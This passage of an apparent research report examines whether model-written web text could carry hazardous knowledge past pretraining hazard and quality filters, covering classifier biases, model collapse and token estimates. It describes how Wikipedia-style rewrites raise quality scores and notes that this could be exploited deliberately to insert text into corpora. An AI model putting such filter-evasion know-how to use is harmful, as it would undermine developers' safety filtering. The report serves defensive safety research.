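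Published tests of hazard filters have not measured this directly, but O'Brien and colleagues' experiments are somewhat reassuring. Their filtered corpus still contained a lot of general biology, presumably including fragments of the knowledge they had tried to remove. The filtered models scored at chance on the completion test, which suggests that models of that size did not reconstruct much from these fragments. Larger models may be better at combining facts, as GPT-4 was in *Connecting the Dots*, and newer crawls may contain more fragments.

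A developer could respond by removing more of the surrounding science, as O'Brien and colleagues' low threshold already does to some extent. But this would also remove more harmless biology, and the filter still could not identify which pages complete a dangerous set.

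## Do quality filters favour model-written explanations?

Quality filters probably favour the way chatbots explain things. Developers trained several widely used filters on model-written examples or on scores from a model. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reports that when a model rewrote 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, the average score rose on all three classifiers tested. It is less clear whether these filters increase the model-written share of a training corpus, because they also remove many commercial pages, and much of the model-written web is commercial.

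A hazardous page has to pass both the hazard filter and the quality filter to reach a filtered model. A quality filter that discards nine pages in ten will normally remove most of the hazardous pages that the hazard filter missed. It will remove fewer if the plain, orderly wording that gets a page past a word list also earns it a high quality score.

### How a classifier learns to recognise good text

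FineWeb-Edu used Llama-3-70B to score 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5. The prompt awards one point for each criterion a page meets, and some of the criteria concern writing style. The first three points go mostly to coherent text on school subjects. The fourth requires a clear and consistent writing style, and the fifth is for pages that are easy to follow and contain nothing complex.

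Running Llama on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers trained a much smaller classifier to imitate it. They used 410,000 of the scored pages for training and the other 50,000 to check the result. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports an F1 of 82 percent for separating pages that score at least 3, the minimum for FineWeb-Edu, from the rest. That figure measures agreement with Llama, not with teachers or scientists. If Llama gives higher scores to prose like its own, the classifier will have learned to do the same. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, cite earlier research in which models favoured their own writing when they graded text.

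The small classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits long pages, it scores only the opening, so a hazardous detail near the end does not affect the score. O'Brien and colleagues' hazard classifier avoids this weakness by scoring every chunk of a long document.

DCLM's simpler classifier uses fastText, a program that sorts documents by the words and short phrases in them. According to *GneissWeb*, the classifier's good examples come from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions with mostly model-written answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page will tend to score well if its vocabulary resembles that of helpful answers from chatbots or Reddit users.

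IBM's GneissWeb corpus combines DCLM's classifier with a second one, also based on fastText, whose training set relies even more on model-written text:

| Label | Documents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 190,000 | Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the model Mixtral |
| Good | 10,000 | Web pages that a larger Mixtral model scored 4 or 5 for educational value |
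| Bad | 200,000 | Web pages that the larger model scored 2 or less |

A program that recognised Mixtral's prose perfectly but could not judge quality would correctly label 190,000 of the 200,000 good documents and all 200,000 bad ones, an accuracy of 97.5 percent. Training on this set therefore puts little pressure on fastText to learn anything else. A classifier trained this way could easily favour pages that sound like Mixtral, although IBM does not report that fastText learned only to recognise Mixtral's prose, and it combines the classifier's scores with several other tests.

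Another test removes pages that are hard to read. It adds the number of words to the number of words with up to three letters, then divides by the number of sentences. A lower score counts as easier. A 100-word passage with 40 of these short words scores 35 if it has four sentences and 14 if it has ten. IBM's researchers adjusted this filter by subject so that it wouldn't discard good science pages just for being difficult. A rewrite that breaks up long sentences will still pass more easily than its source.

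A hazardous page's difficulty matters as much as its style. Llama scored pages for FineWeb-Edu under instructions to focus on knowledge suitable for schoolchildren, so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers. A journal paper on a dangerous microbe may therefore lose points for complexity that a beginner's guide to the same microbe would keep. The guide would also lose points if it went into advanced laboratory detail, so the most dangerous pages may not benefit most. But the instructions did not keep scholarly writing out altogether. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu were better at predicting academic papers than models trained on FineWeb as a whole.

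### What a Wikipedia-style rewrite does to the score

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much a page's score depends on presentation. They drew 100,000 pages at random from FineWeb and had Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, rewrite them. The rewrites had to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two that Nvidia built for Nemotron-CC.

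| Classifier | Average score before | Average score after | Pages that rose from 2 or less to at least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract puts the last figure for FineWeb-Edu at about 7 percent.)

These percentages are large for such a strict filter. FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 8 percent of FineWeb's tokens, so another 6 percent of pages would nearly double the selection. This comparison is rough because it mixes tokens with pages and ignores any pages that fell below the threshold after rewriting.

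In one published example, a customer's review of a chocolate tea scored 0.52. Qwen's version, which describes the same tea in the third person under a formal heading, scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to the nearest whole number, so the rewritten review would count as a 3 and enter the corpus. A lesson plan on binary code went from 4.17 to 4.15, so rewriting evidently barely changes the score of a page that already reads like teaching material.

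Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test with FineWeb-Edu's classifier on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, and rewriting raised the average score in every one. Science pages were among the highest-scoring even before rewriting.

Part of the problem seems to be the scores the classifiers learned from. Three master's students graded 100 pages by the same criteria as Llama 3.1 70B and scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages is probably smaller.

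This experiment measures the effect of Wikipedia style rather than of model authorship. If human editors had rewritten the same pages in that style, the scores might have risen just as much. The distinction matters little for reabsorption, because models paraphrase far more cheaply than people do. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also warn that someone could deliberately use this weakness to get text into a corpus.

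*It's All Training* (2026) offers some evidence about text that models composed rather than reworded. It describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, largely as questions with reasoned answers. An automatic annotator called Propella-1 rated SYNTH higher for educational value than any other open corpus in the comparison, including Nemotron-CC and FineWiki, a corpus of Wikipedia text. However, the choice of subjects may account for some of the difference, because most of SYNTH's sources come from a list of articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important.

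### The odds of passing both filters

If a hazard filter misses a share m of hazardous pages, and the quality filter keeps a share q of the missed ones, then a share m × q reaches the corpus. Suppose that the web contains 1,000 technical pages on a dangerous subject and 1,000 plain rewrites of them. The hazard filter misses 2 percent of the technical pages, like O'Brien and colleagues' word list in its test, and the quality filter keeps 8 percent, its average for all text. For the rewrites, assume for illustration that these rates are 10 and 16 percent:

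technical pages: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.08 = 1.6

plain rewrites: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.16 = 16

In this example, a rewrite is five times as likely to pass the hazard filter and twice as likely to pass the quality filter, so it is ten times as likely to pass both. If wording helps with both filters, the advantages multiply, and even modest ones produce a large combined advantage.

The quality filter still removes most of the hazardous pages. Without it, 20 technical pages and 100 rewrites would have reached the corpus. But the filter also shrinks the rest of the corpus, so a developer who wants to train on a fixed number of tokens will repeat what is left. Because the filter keeps rewrites at twice the average rate, filtering doubles their share of the corpus. They would therefore appear about twice as often during training, though in fewer distinct versions. Under these conditions, a quality filter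 reduces a model's exposure to hazardous text only if it keeps hazardous pages at a below-average rate.

The effect is stronger if a developer repeats the best-scoring pages, as the Olmo team does. A hazardous explainer in the top 5 percent would appear seven times in the team's example mixture.

### What the filters discard

Quality filters can let through even machine-generated nonsense if its format is right. FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3.0 percent of the nonsense pages from Nepenthes. But *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports another test of such pages, in which adding a full stop to the end of every paragraph raised the share that survived cleaning from 16.4 to 91.9 percent. FineWeb has a similar punctuation rule, which drops a page if no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation. Language models punctuate their text correctly, so such a rule does not exclude it.

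The same paper examined code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers plausible but faulty material to spoil training data. About two thirds of the samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6 percent of them passed a public cleaning pipeline for code, compared with 95.0 percent of real source code. The pipeline checked the form of the code but not whether it worked.

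A quality filter that ignores correctness will pass faulty procedures as readily as working ones. Some of the model-written instructions that get through will therefore be wrong, so a count of surviving pages somewhat overstates the danger of reabsorption.

Subject matter provides better evidence that quality filters may disfavour model-written pages. FineWeb-Edu's developers compared 50,000 of its documents with 50,000 from FineWeb and found that the classifier had increased the share of pages about education, history, culture and politics, and reduced the share about business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and property. He and Govindan found that half of machine-written sites offer services or sell goods. A filter that removes most commercial pages will therefore remove many model-written ones, however it treats style, and this could cancel out the advantage of polished prose.

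This is unlikely to help with hazardous pages, because most of them concern science or technology. A quality filter would favour both the subject and the style of a model-written explainer on toxins. Filtering could therefore reduce the model-written share of a corpus while keeping an unusually large proportion of the few model-written pages that are hazardous.

### Does filtering raise the model-written share?

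Desai and colleagues mention a finding from Russell and colleagues' *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (2026) that a detector labelled 31.1 percent of quality-filtered web tokens from August 2026 as AI-generated. For the same month, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8 percent of English-only pages contained model-written text before filtering. Taken at face value, these figures imply that filtering barely changed the share of model-written text.

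They are not directly comparable, though, because one counts tokens and the other counts pages, which may be only partly model-written and differ in length. Both facts affect the share of tokens before filtering, which can be called p. If s is the share after filtering, the effect of the filter is:

relative survival = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

This is the chance that a model-written token survives the filter, divided by the chance for a human-written one. A value above 1 means that the filter favours model-written text. With s at 31.1 percent, the answer depends heavily on what the web looked like beforehand:

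| Assumption about pages that contain model-written text | Share of tokens before filtering | Relative survival |
|---|---|---|
| As long as other English pages, and entirely model-written | 32.8% | 0.92 |
| As long as other English pages, and half model-written | 16.4% | 2.3 |
| Twice as long as other English pages, and entirely model-written | 49.4% | 0.46 |
| Pages in all languages, equally long, and entirely model-written | 24% | 1.4 |

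The 31.1 percent figure could result from a filter that keeps model-written text more than twice as readily as human text, or from one that keeps it less than half as readily. Unlike the estimate by Visokay and colleagues, the figure may also leave out edited text and ignore the detector's mistakes. It is therefore no evidence for or against the claim that quality filters enrich a corpus with model-written text.

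It does show that quality filtering leaves a great deal of model-written text in place. If a developer filtered a 2026 crawl for quality, nearly a third of the remaining text would still be chatbot prose.

Researchers could settle whether quality filters favour model-written text by running one detector on the same pages before and after filtering and counting tokens both times. To assess reabsorption, they would also need separate counts for science pages, because an average over all subjects would mostly reflect recipes and product descriptions.

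### How models trained on newer crawls performed

Evidence from early crawls gives developers little reason to remove model-written text to improve their models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an article about the dataset the company built, compares 96 crawls that run to April 2024. For each crawl, the researchers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on different random samples of 27 billion tokens, and averaged their results on standard tests.

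Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the last few did well. The researchers wondered whether text from chatbots was the reason. They had no reliable way to detect such text, so they counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". The frequency of these terms was roughly constant until the crawl from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

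Hugging Face concludes only that the extra model-written text does not seem to do drastic harm. The crawls differ in other ways, and the researchers found no firm explanation for the differences in performance. Some of the improvement could also have come from test questions and answers posted online, although the researchers looked for this and could not confirm it. According to the trend that Visokay and colleagues estimate, only 7 or 8 percent of pages with enough text to analyse contained model-written text in April 2024, a third of the share in August 2026. A harmful effect too weak to notice at 8 percent might be obvious at 24 percent. Hugging Face also cautions that the result may not hold for training runs that are much longer.

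These models were trained on text that had been cleaned and deduplicated but not filtered by the educational classifier, so the comparison can't show whether the classifier selects good or bad model-written pages. The comparison also used tests of common sense and general knowledge, and those scores might not change even if a crawl restored knowledge of a dangerous subject. A developer who watched only those scores would then see no reason to treat newer crawls differently.

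### Will large developers keep strict quality filters?

Technical reports from 2026 show that several developers still use such filters on recent crawls. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu pages that scored at least 3, from crawls between 2021 and 2025. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) uses Nemotron-CC, whose classifiers sort pages into five quality tiers, so a developer can choose different tiers at different stages of training.

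*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) uses data up to October 2025, when about 17 percent of pages with enough text would have contained model-written text if the same trend held. Its developers trained versions of Qwen to score every document for qualities including factual accuracy, coherence, grammar, density of information, depth and safety, and kept only documents with a high combined score. If the scores are averaged, high marks for clarity and depth could offset a low mark for safety. A hazard filter that can reject a page regardless of its other scores avoids this problem.

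Strict filters may not stay in use, however. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto argue that they help mainly when computing power is scarce. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, ranging from a loose one that removed non-English pages to the full DCLM procedure, which left 2.1 percent of the tokens. They then trained models of increasing size on each version, repeating the data many times. Small models did best on filtered text, but once a model had at least 330 million parameters and had trained long enough, the unfiltered sample gave the best results.

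This held even though they measured success by how well the models predicted clean text, including FineWeb-Edu and the model-written Cosmopedia. A large enough model apparently learns to keep the low-quality text separate and still gains something from it.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full DCLM pool of 240 trillion tokens would begin to beat training on a moderately filtered version at about 10^30 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They put the largest training runs so far at about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. If so, large developers will have reason to keep filtering for quality for several more years, though perhaps less strictly as they gain computing power. The projection extends a trend from samples of at most 10 billion tokens, so the crossing point could be quite different. They also say it is unclear whether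 the growing share of model-written text in newer crawls will be harmful.

Looser filters would reduce the advantage of polished explanations by letting in badly written pages too, but they would not necessarily make a filtered model safer. In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data. Models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled pages, presumably because related words still appeared on the same page. If a large model can learn from scrambled pages, it can probably learn from a garbled or poorly translated account of something dangerous, which a quality filter would now discard.

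A developer can stop filtering for quality and still filter for hazards, but the hazard filter then has much more text to screen. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the unfiltered text was about 48 times as large as the version that went through DCLM's full procedure. The unfiltered text would include many kinds of text on which nobody has measured the hazard filter's recall, and no later step would remove the hazardous pages the filter missed.

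## Does model-written text lose the rare details that matter?

Models do lose rare details, especially when they summarise a text or train on each other's output for many generations, but this loss gives a filtered model only limited protection. Developers without hazard filters keep training on the original human text, so the facts in their models' web text may have passed through only one model since a human wrote them down. Current models can also state many rare facts when asked, even though they seldom mention them otherwise.

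The argument that model-written text conveys hazardous knowledge poorly rests on two claims. The first is that building a weapon depends on tail knowledge, meaning facts that appear in very few documents, such as an exact setting or the reason an obvious method fails. The second is that models omit or garble such facts when they write. If both are true, the web could fill up with chatbot-written introductions to dangerous subjects that lack the details needed to act on them. Researchers have tested the second claim much more thoroughly than the first.

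### Model collapse

The best-known evidence comes from research on model collapse, in which models deteriorate when trained on the output of earlier models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare items, and a late stage, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data.

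Chance alone can cause the early stage. Suppose that one document in a corpus of 1,000 mentions a certain fault in pottery glazes. A model learns the corpus perfectly, so each document it writes has a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning the fault. If it writes 1,000 new documents, the chance that none of them mentions it is:

(1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent

If the next model trains only on those documents, neither it nor any later model in the series can learn about the fault. A fact that survives the first round faces a similar risk in the next. The table gives the approximate chance that a fact has disappeared.

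| Rounds of copying | Fact starts in 1 of 1,000 documents | Fact starts in 10 of 1,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 2 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 73% | 4% |
| 10 | 84% | 18% |

Real models also make mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The models became worse at predicting the original articles, and some later models produced text that the first would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

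### When human text stays in the mixture

Many experiments on model collapse discard all the human text after the first round of training, which no developer does. In practice, model-written text accumulates alongside older human text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of collapse. They argue that the most alarming predictions rest on the unrealistic assumption that the human text is discarded. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that a model's average error soon levels off when text accumulates, but keeps growing if each batch of text replaces the last.

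*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. It reports that training on a mixture of real and synthetic data generally causes some lasting damage unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that the damage can be greater in larger models. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. A model whose error rises and then levels off has collapsed if any lasting loss counts, but not if the error has to grow without limit.

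Average error is also a poor measure of whether a model retains rare facts, because the model can forget many of them while the average barely changes. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare material to disappear even under realistic conditions, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. They calculate that, with web-sized data, developers could train trillions of models before total collapse, in which every document ends up the same. The table above shows that rare facts can vanish far sooner.

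Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured the loss of rare items directly. In one experiment, a simple model that predicts words from three-word sequences trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and then on a series of corpora that contained its own output. After 12 rounds, the share of rare words still in the corpus depended on how much human text Le had added each time:

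| Human text in each new corpus | Rare words left |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 49% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 50% | 86% |
| All earlier text kept | 100% |

Le describes the process with a short formula. If the world doesn't change, the share of facts that survive into the next round is:

next share = φ + (1 − φ) × σ × current share

Here φ is the chance that the human text in the new corpus supplies a fact, and σ is the chance that the model-written text passes it on. If φ is 0.3 and σ is 0.6, the share settles at 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), or about 52 percent. If φ is zero, each round multiplies the share by σ, so the share shrinks towards zero.

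A hazard filter pushes φ towards zero for hazardous facts because it removes the human pages that state them. If a developer then trained only on text from its own filtered models, any hazardous facts that remained would gradually fade. But the model-written text in a crawl comes from many developers, and those without hazard filters still train on the human pages, so each of their new models can learn the facts from the original source. The losses that build up over ten rounds therefore matter much less to reabsorption than those from one or two.

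Even so, a small model can lose many facts. Le invented 2,000 people, assigned each to a city, and trained OPT-125m on sentences about where they lived. In each later round, a new model started from Meta's original parameters and trained on text that was 30 percent direct statements of the facts and 70 percent the previous model's output. These later models gave the correct city for 19 percent of the people, compared with 55 percent for models trained only on direct statements. When each later model started from the previous model's parameters instead, the figure rose to 65 percent, because the models added new facts to those already learned.

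Some of the facts also went out of date. When 40 percent of the people moved between rounds, the models that kept earlier parameters named a former city for 21 percent of people. Cyber knowledge is more likely to go out of date than chemistry or biology knowledge, because programmers fix the flaws that attackers rely on.

Filters can speed up the loss of rare details. In another of Le's tests, OPT-125m trained on its own output after a filter kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability. 5 percent of rare words survived, compared with 57 percent when the filter kept a random half. If developers' quality filters also favour typical text, they may remove unusual details from model-written pages. However, most of those filters score educational value rather than probability, so the effect could be much smaller.

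The loss should be slower when different models write the text, since a fact that one model omits may appear in another's output. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports such a benefit. Most collapse experiments follow a single lineage of models, so they may overstate how quickly facts disappear from a web written by many different models.

### What repeated rewriting removes

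Facts can also disappear without any training, when one model rewrites another's text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed an invented news article about library renovations through a chain of 100 rewrites by Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each time, they asked the model to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Across 100 repetitions of the experiment, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the losses came in the first 20 rewrites. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50.

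The name of the city always survived, and sums of money and quantities usually did. About a third of dates and vote counts survived to the end. Percentages, durations, quotations and expressions of doubt mostly disappeared, often within three steps. The same process might preserve the amounts in technical instructions but lose the times. But the article contained only one duration, which mattered little to the story, and a model might preserve times more reliably in instructions.

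Ghafouri and Ferrara's request to share only the important parts also encouraged the model to cut details. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an earlier experiment in which 15 models relayed a message under instructions to be as accurate as possible. Without those instructions, the meaning drifted significantly faster. Content sites probably give instructions more like Ghafouri and Ferrara's.

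Translation causes a different kind of damage. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* tested this by having small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. With Llama 3.1 8B, news articles lost factual accuracy 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. One text originally reported that slabs had fallen from a lorry and written off a £50,000 car, and that the driver had been fined. After ten rounds through Thai, it reported that a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100, it reported that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. More restrictive instructions and less random output reduced the damage.

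Few web pages are rewritten anywhere near 100 times. But most of the loss in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment came early, so even a few careless summaries could remove much of a page's detail.

### Similarity and accuracy on the real web

Dolezal and colleagues looked for similar effects in their samples of newly archived sites by measuring how close the pages were to one another in meaning. Sites with signs of AI writing had an average similarity of 0.0701, 33 percent higher than the 0.0526 for the others. Pages were also more alike in months when models had written more of them.

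Both scores are low on a scale where identical pages score 1. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, because machine-written sites more often belong to businesses, and two plumbers' pages resemble each other whether a person or a model wrote them. High similarity also doesn't mean that pages lack detail, because two thorough accounts of the same procedure would score as more alike than two vague essays on different subjects.

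Dolezal and colleagues also checked facts, using a model to extract up to five verifiable claims from each page and 50 paid annotators to search for evidence about them. The share of false claims did not rise with the share of model-written text. If anything, it fell slightly, but chance could easily explain the drop. About 75 percent of the American adults the researchers surveyed had said they were coming across more false information as AI content spread.

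This is reassuring about large changes in accuracy, but the test could have missed a small one. Each annotator checked claims from five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month. Annotators could also answer that there was not enough evidence, and the error rate counted only the claims they found to be false, so it could have missed mistakes in obscure technical details. The error rate also didn't measure omissions, so a page could leave out every rare fact about its subject and still have no errors.

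### What models know and what they volunteer

Larger models recall many more rare facts than small ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested a range of models on 1,094 questions about obscure subjects. The three strongest gave no correct answer only 2.2 to 2.7 percent of the time. Many questions had several correct answers, and listing them all was harder. Open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters listed every correct answer for 5.5 percent of questions on average, while the best model with more than a trillion did so for 52.4 percent.

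*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found a similar pattern for scholarly references. Recall improved with model size and with the amount of training text about the subject. Larger size mainly helped with less-cited work, since models already did well on famous papers. When a model was too small or the subject too rare, the model made up references that followed a standard template.

A model may also fail to produce a fact it has stored. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts in one test, but often could not recall them, especially the rare ones. Letting the models reason before answering helped them recall some of the facts they had missed.

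All of these tests ask for a particular fact, whereas someone who wants an article usually makes a general request. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) studied what models write when given requests such as a short story about a well-known chemist. For each profession, all the models together named only 2 to 24 percent of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list. Asking for well-known people favoured famous names, but the models' answers also lacked variety in mathematics. When asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, they gave only Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200.

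Asking for alternatives produced many more valid names from every model tested. In the most extreme case, ordinary requests produced only about 1 percent of what repeated questioning could. Repeated questioning also led to more mistakes, and 71 percent of the names from one older model, Qwen 2.5, were invalid.

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the range of facts in ordinary answers by collecting 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, and splitting them into 70 million claims. Their diversity score equals the number of different claims if all are equally common, and is lower if a few dominate. Newer models generally scored higher than older ones, but the best, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the top results of a Google search scored 3,110. Larger models gave a narrower range of claims than smaller ones, even though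 other studies show that larger models can recall more.

The rare details that reach the web therefore depend heavily on what people ask for. A thousand general articles about glazes might all omit the fault in the earlier example, while a model might describe it fully in one conversation with a persistent potter. The collapse calculation assumed that a model mentions each fact as often as its training data did. If people's questions led it to mention the fault in 5 of every 1,000 documents instead of 1, the chance of losing it in one round would fall from 37 percent to 0.7 percent. Refusals reduce the number of such answers about weapons, but the shared Grok conversations show that models do not always refuse.

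### Search and the collection of scattered facts

A model that searches before it writes doesn't have to rely on memory. When Wright and colleagues gave models passages from the top 20 search results for each topic, the diversity score was on average about 70 percent higher than for answers from memory. They left out very obscure topics, so the result doesn't show how well a search tool finds rare details. Still, an AI agent that reads several sources can include facts that the underlying model never learned or would not have mentioned.

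If those sources are ordinary web pages, the agent mostly adds copies of facts already in the crawl. It adds new facts when it draws on a source outside the crawl, such as a scanned manual or a paywalled article.

Model-written text can also bring together facts that people had published separately. Suppose six pages each explain one part of a process, and none mentions the others. A reader would have to find all six and work out how they fit together, and a model would have to connect them during training. *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can sometimes do this, but not reliably. A single page that explains the whole process removes the difficulty for both. Model-written text could therefore make rare knowledge easier to learn overall, even if most pages contain less of it than their sources.

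But a hazard filter can also catch such a page more easily. It may have been right to keep all six original pages, because each was harmless on its own, while the combined page is openly about the dangerous process. It isn't clear whether this outweighs the added harm when a combined page does get through, because researchers do not appear to have measured either effect with hazardous or proxy material.

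### How much depends on rare facts

Weapons plausibly depend on rare knowledge, but there is little published evidence that they do. Some of the relevant knowledge is evidently not especially rare, since even O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small unfiltered model learned part of the proxy knowledge from general training text.

A large body of intermediate knowledge lies between introductory facts and rare details. It includes standard laboratory techniques, the meaning of technical terms and the usual causes of failure, all of which textbooks, lecture notes and forums repeat many times. Models reproduce common facts well, and in Le's experiment, knowledge of the most frequently mentioned people barely declined over ten rounds of copying. Model-written text therefore probably carries intermediate knowledge well, even if it carries rare details badly.

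Whether rare details matter more than intermediate knowledge depends on who is using the model. An expert already has the intermediate knowledge and would gain only from details that are hard to find, while a novice may be unable to use those details without first learning the basics. The loss of rare details is therefore less reassuring if the main concern is that models could help novices.

The scope of the filter also matters. If a developer removes only a few highly specific facts, model-written text may seldom bring them back. O'Brien and colleagues removed a much broader range of biology, including common techniques, and a filter that broad has to keep out many facts that chatbots explain often and well.

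### Confident errors

Rewriting can make a doubtful claim sound well established. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) found that repeatedly paraphrasing medical text produced a growing number of versions that sounded more certain than the original. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hesitant to completely certain. All ten ended up sounding moderately confident, so someone who read only the final versions would have had little chance of telling which claims had been tentative. In their experiments, people who read relayed texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

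Errors can make a set of instructions useless. If a procedure has ten steps, and a page gets each step right 80 percent of the time, the chance that the whole page is right is:

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent

Some procedures tolerate a wrong step, and others don't. For those that don't, a person who follows one model-written page will usually fail.

A model trains on many pages, so some of their errors can cancel out. Suppose that nine pages describe the same ten-step procedure, each with 80 percent accuracy per step, and that their errors are independent. The correct version of a given step will be in the majority about 98 percent of the time. A model that learned the majority version of every step would have about an 82 percent chance of getting all ten right.

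Errors on the web are often correlated, because models learn from the same sources and from one another's output. Extra copies of a shared mistake reinforce it, and the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" persisted in several models. Le simulated models that always repeat the majority view and found them slow to correct outdated facts. To reach the same accuracy, they needed 32 percent of their training text to come from people who had checked the facts themselves, compared with 12 percent for models that repeat each version as often as it appears.

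O'Brien and colleagues tried false papers as a defence and found that training on errors does not reliably make a filtered model worse at a subject. Test scores often rose after the training, but this doesn't prove that the model could have given correct instructions.

Errors are most likely to stop a novice, who can't recognise them and may not know why an attempt failed. An expert can often spot and correct a wrong value, and may still learn something from the rest of the page. A novice with access to a capable model could ask it to check the instructions, but the model might refuse or repeat the mistake.

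## How much hazardous text would a filtered model need to relearn what was removed?

The amount of text a filtered model would need depends on whether the developer removed a broad subject or a few specific facts. In experiments, filtered models needed tens of millions to about a billion tokens of concentrated text to relearn a subject, while large models can sometimes learn a single fact from about ten documents. None of these experiments used real weapons knowledge. By a rough estimate, a training run of 10 trillion tokens would include between 250,000 and 25 million tokens of hazardous model-written text that the filter missed. That is probably too little to relearn a whole subject, but it could teach a model some individual facts.

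### A rough estimate

The estimate multiplies four quantities:

hazardous model-written tokens = corpus size × model-written share × hazardous fraction × (1 − filter recall)

Suppose that a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of web text, and that models wrote a quarter of it, roughly their share in recent crawls. Suppose also that one in a million of the model-written tokens is hazardous and that the filter has 90 percent recall:

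10 trillion × 0.25 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 250,000 tokens

Documents in the web corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used average about 1,200 tokens, so this is roughly 200 pages. If one in ten thousand tokens were hazardous, 25 million tokens would get through, or about 20,000 pages.

The filter's recall affects the amount of hazardous text that gets through less than the hazardous fraction does. If one token in a million is hazardous, a filter with 98 percent recall would let through 50,000 hazardous tokens. A filter with 44 percent recall, which Mendu and colleagues' classifier achieved for hate and violence, would let through 1.4 million. A developer who repeats the best-scoring pages seven times could multiply any of these figures by up to seven.

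The hazardous fraction is the weakest part of the estimate because it depends on what the developer wants to remove, and no one has measured it well. Working instructions for a weapon may well be rarer than one token in a million. The proxy knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues removed is far more common. With the classifier's threshold set at 0.5, their two-stage filter removed 0.94 percent of web documents. If model-written text contained that much proxy knowledge, more than 2 billion tokens of it would get past a filter with 90 percent recall. The true figure is probably lower because many model-written pages are commercial.

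### Comparison with deliberate retraining

O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, and the models still knew less than the unfiltered one. That amount of text is 1,200 times the estimate of 250,000 tokens and 12 times the estimate of 25 million, which is reassuring, though the comparison is rough.

The researchers stopped at 300 million tokens, and a longer run might have closed the gap. They call this "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, because anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably do it for thousands more. They also trained the models on the same papers twice, so the data contained only about 150 million distinct tokens.

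The retraining text was also much more concentrated than hazardous text in a web crawl would be. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 25 million hazardous tokens are one in 400,000, so a model could forget a fact before seeing it again. But a model might learn more from the scattered text because it appears during pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite evidence in *Beyond Data Filtering* that a model may learn less from the same text when it is added afterward.

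The answer also depends on the model's size and the choice of test. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models generally learn more from the same text. The test questions covered a wide range of biology used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so a model could fail most of them and still have learned the few facts someone needed.

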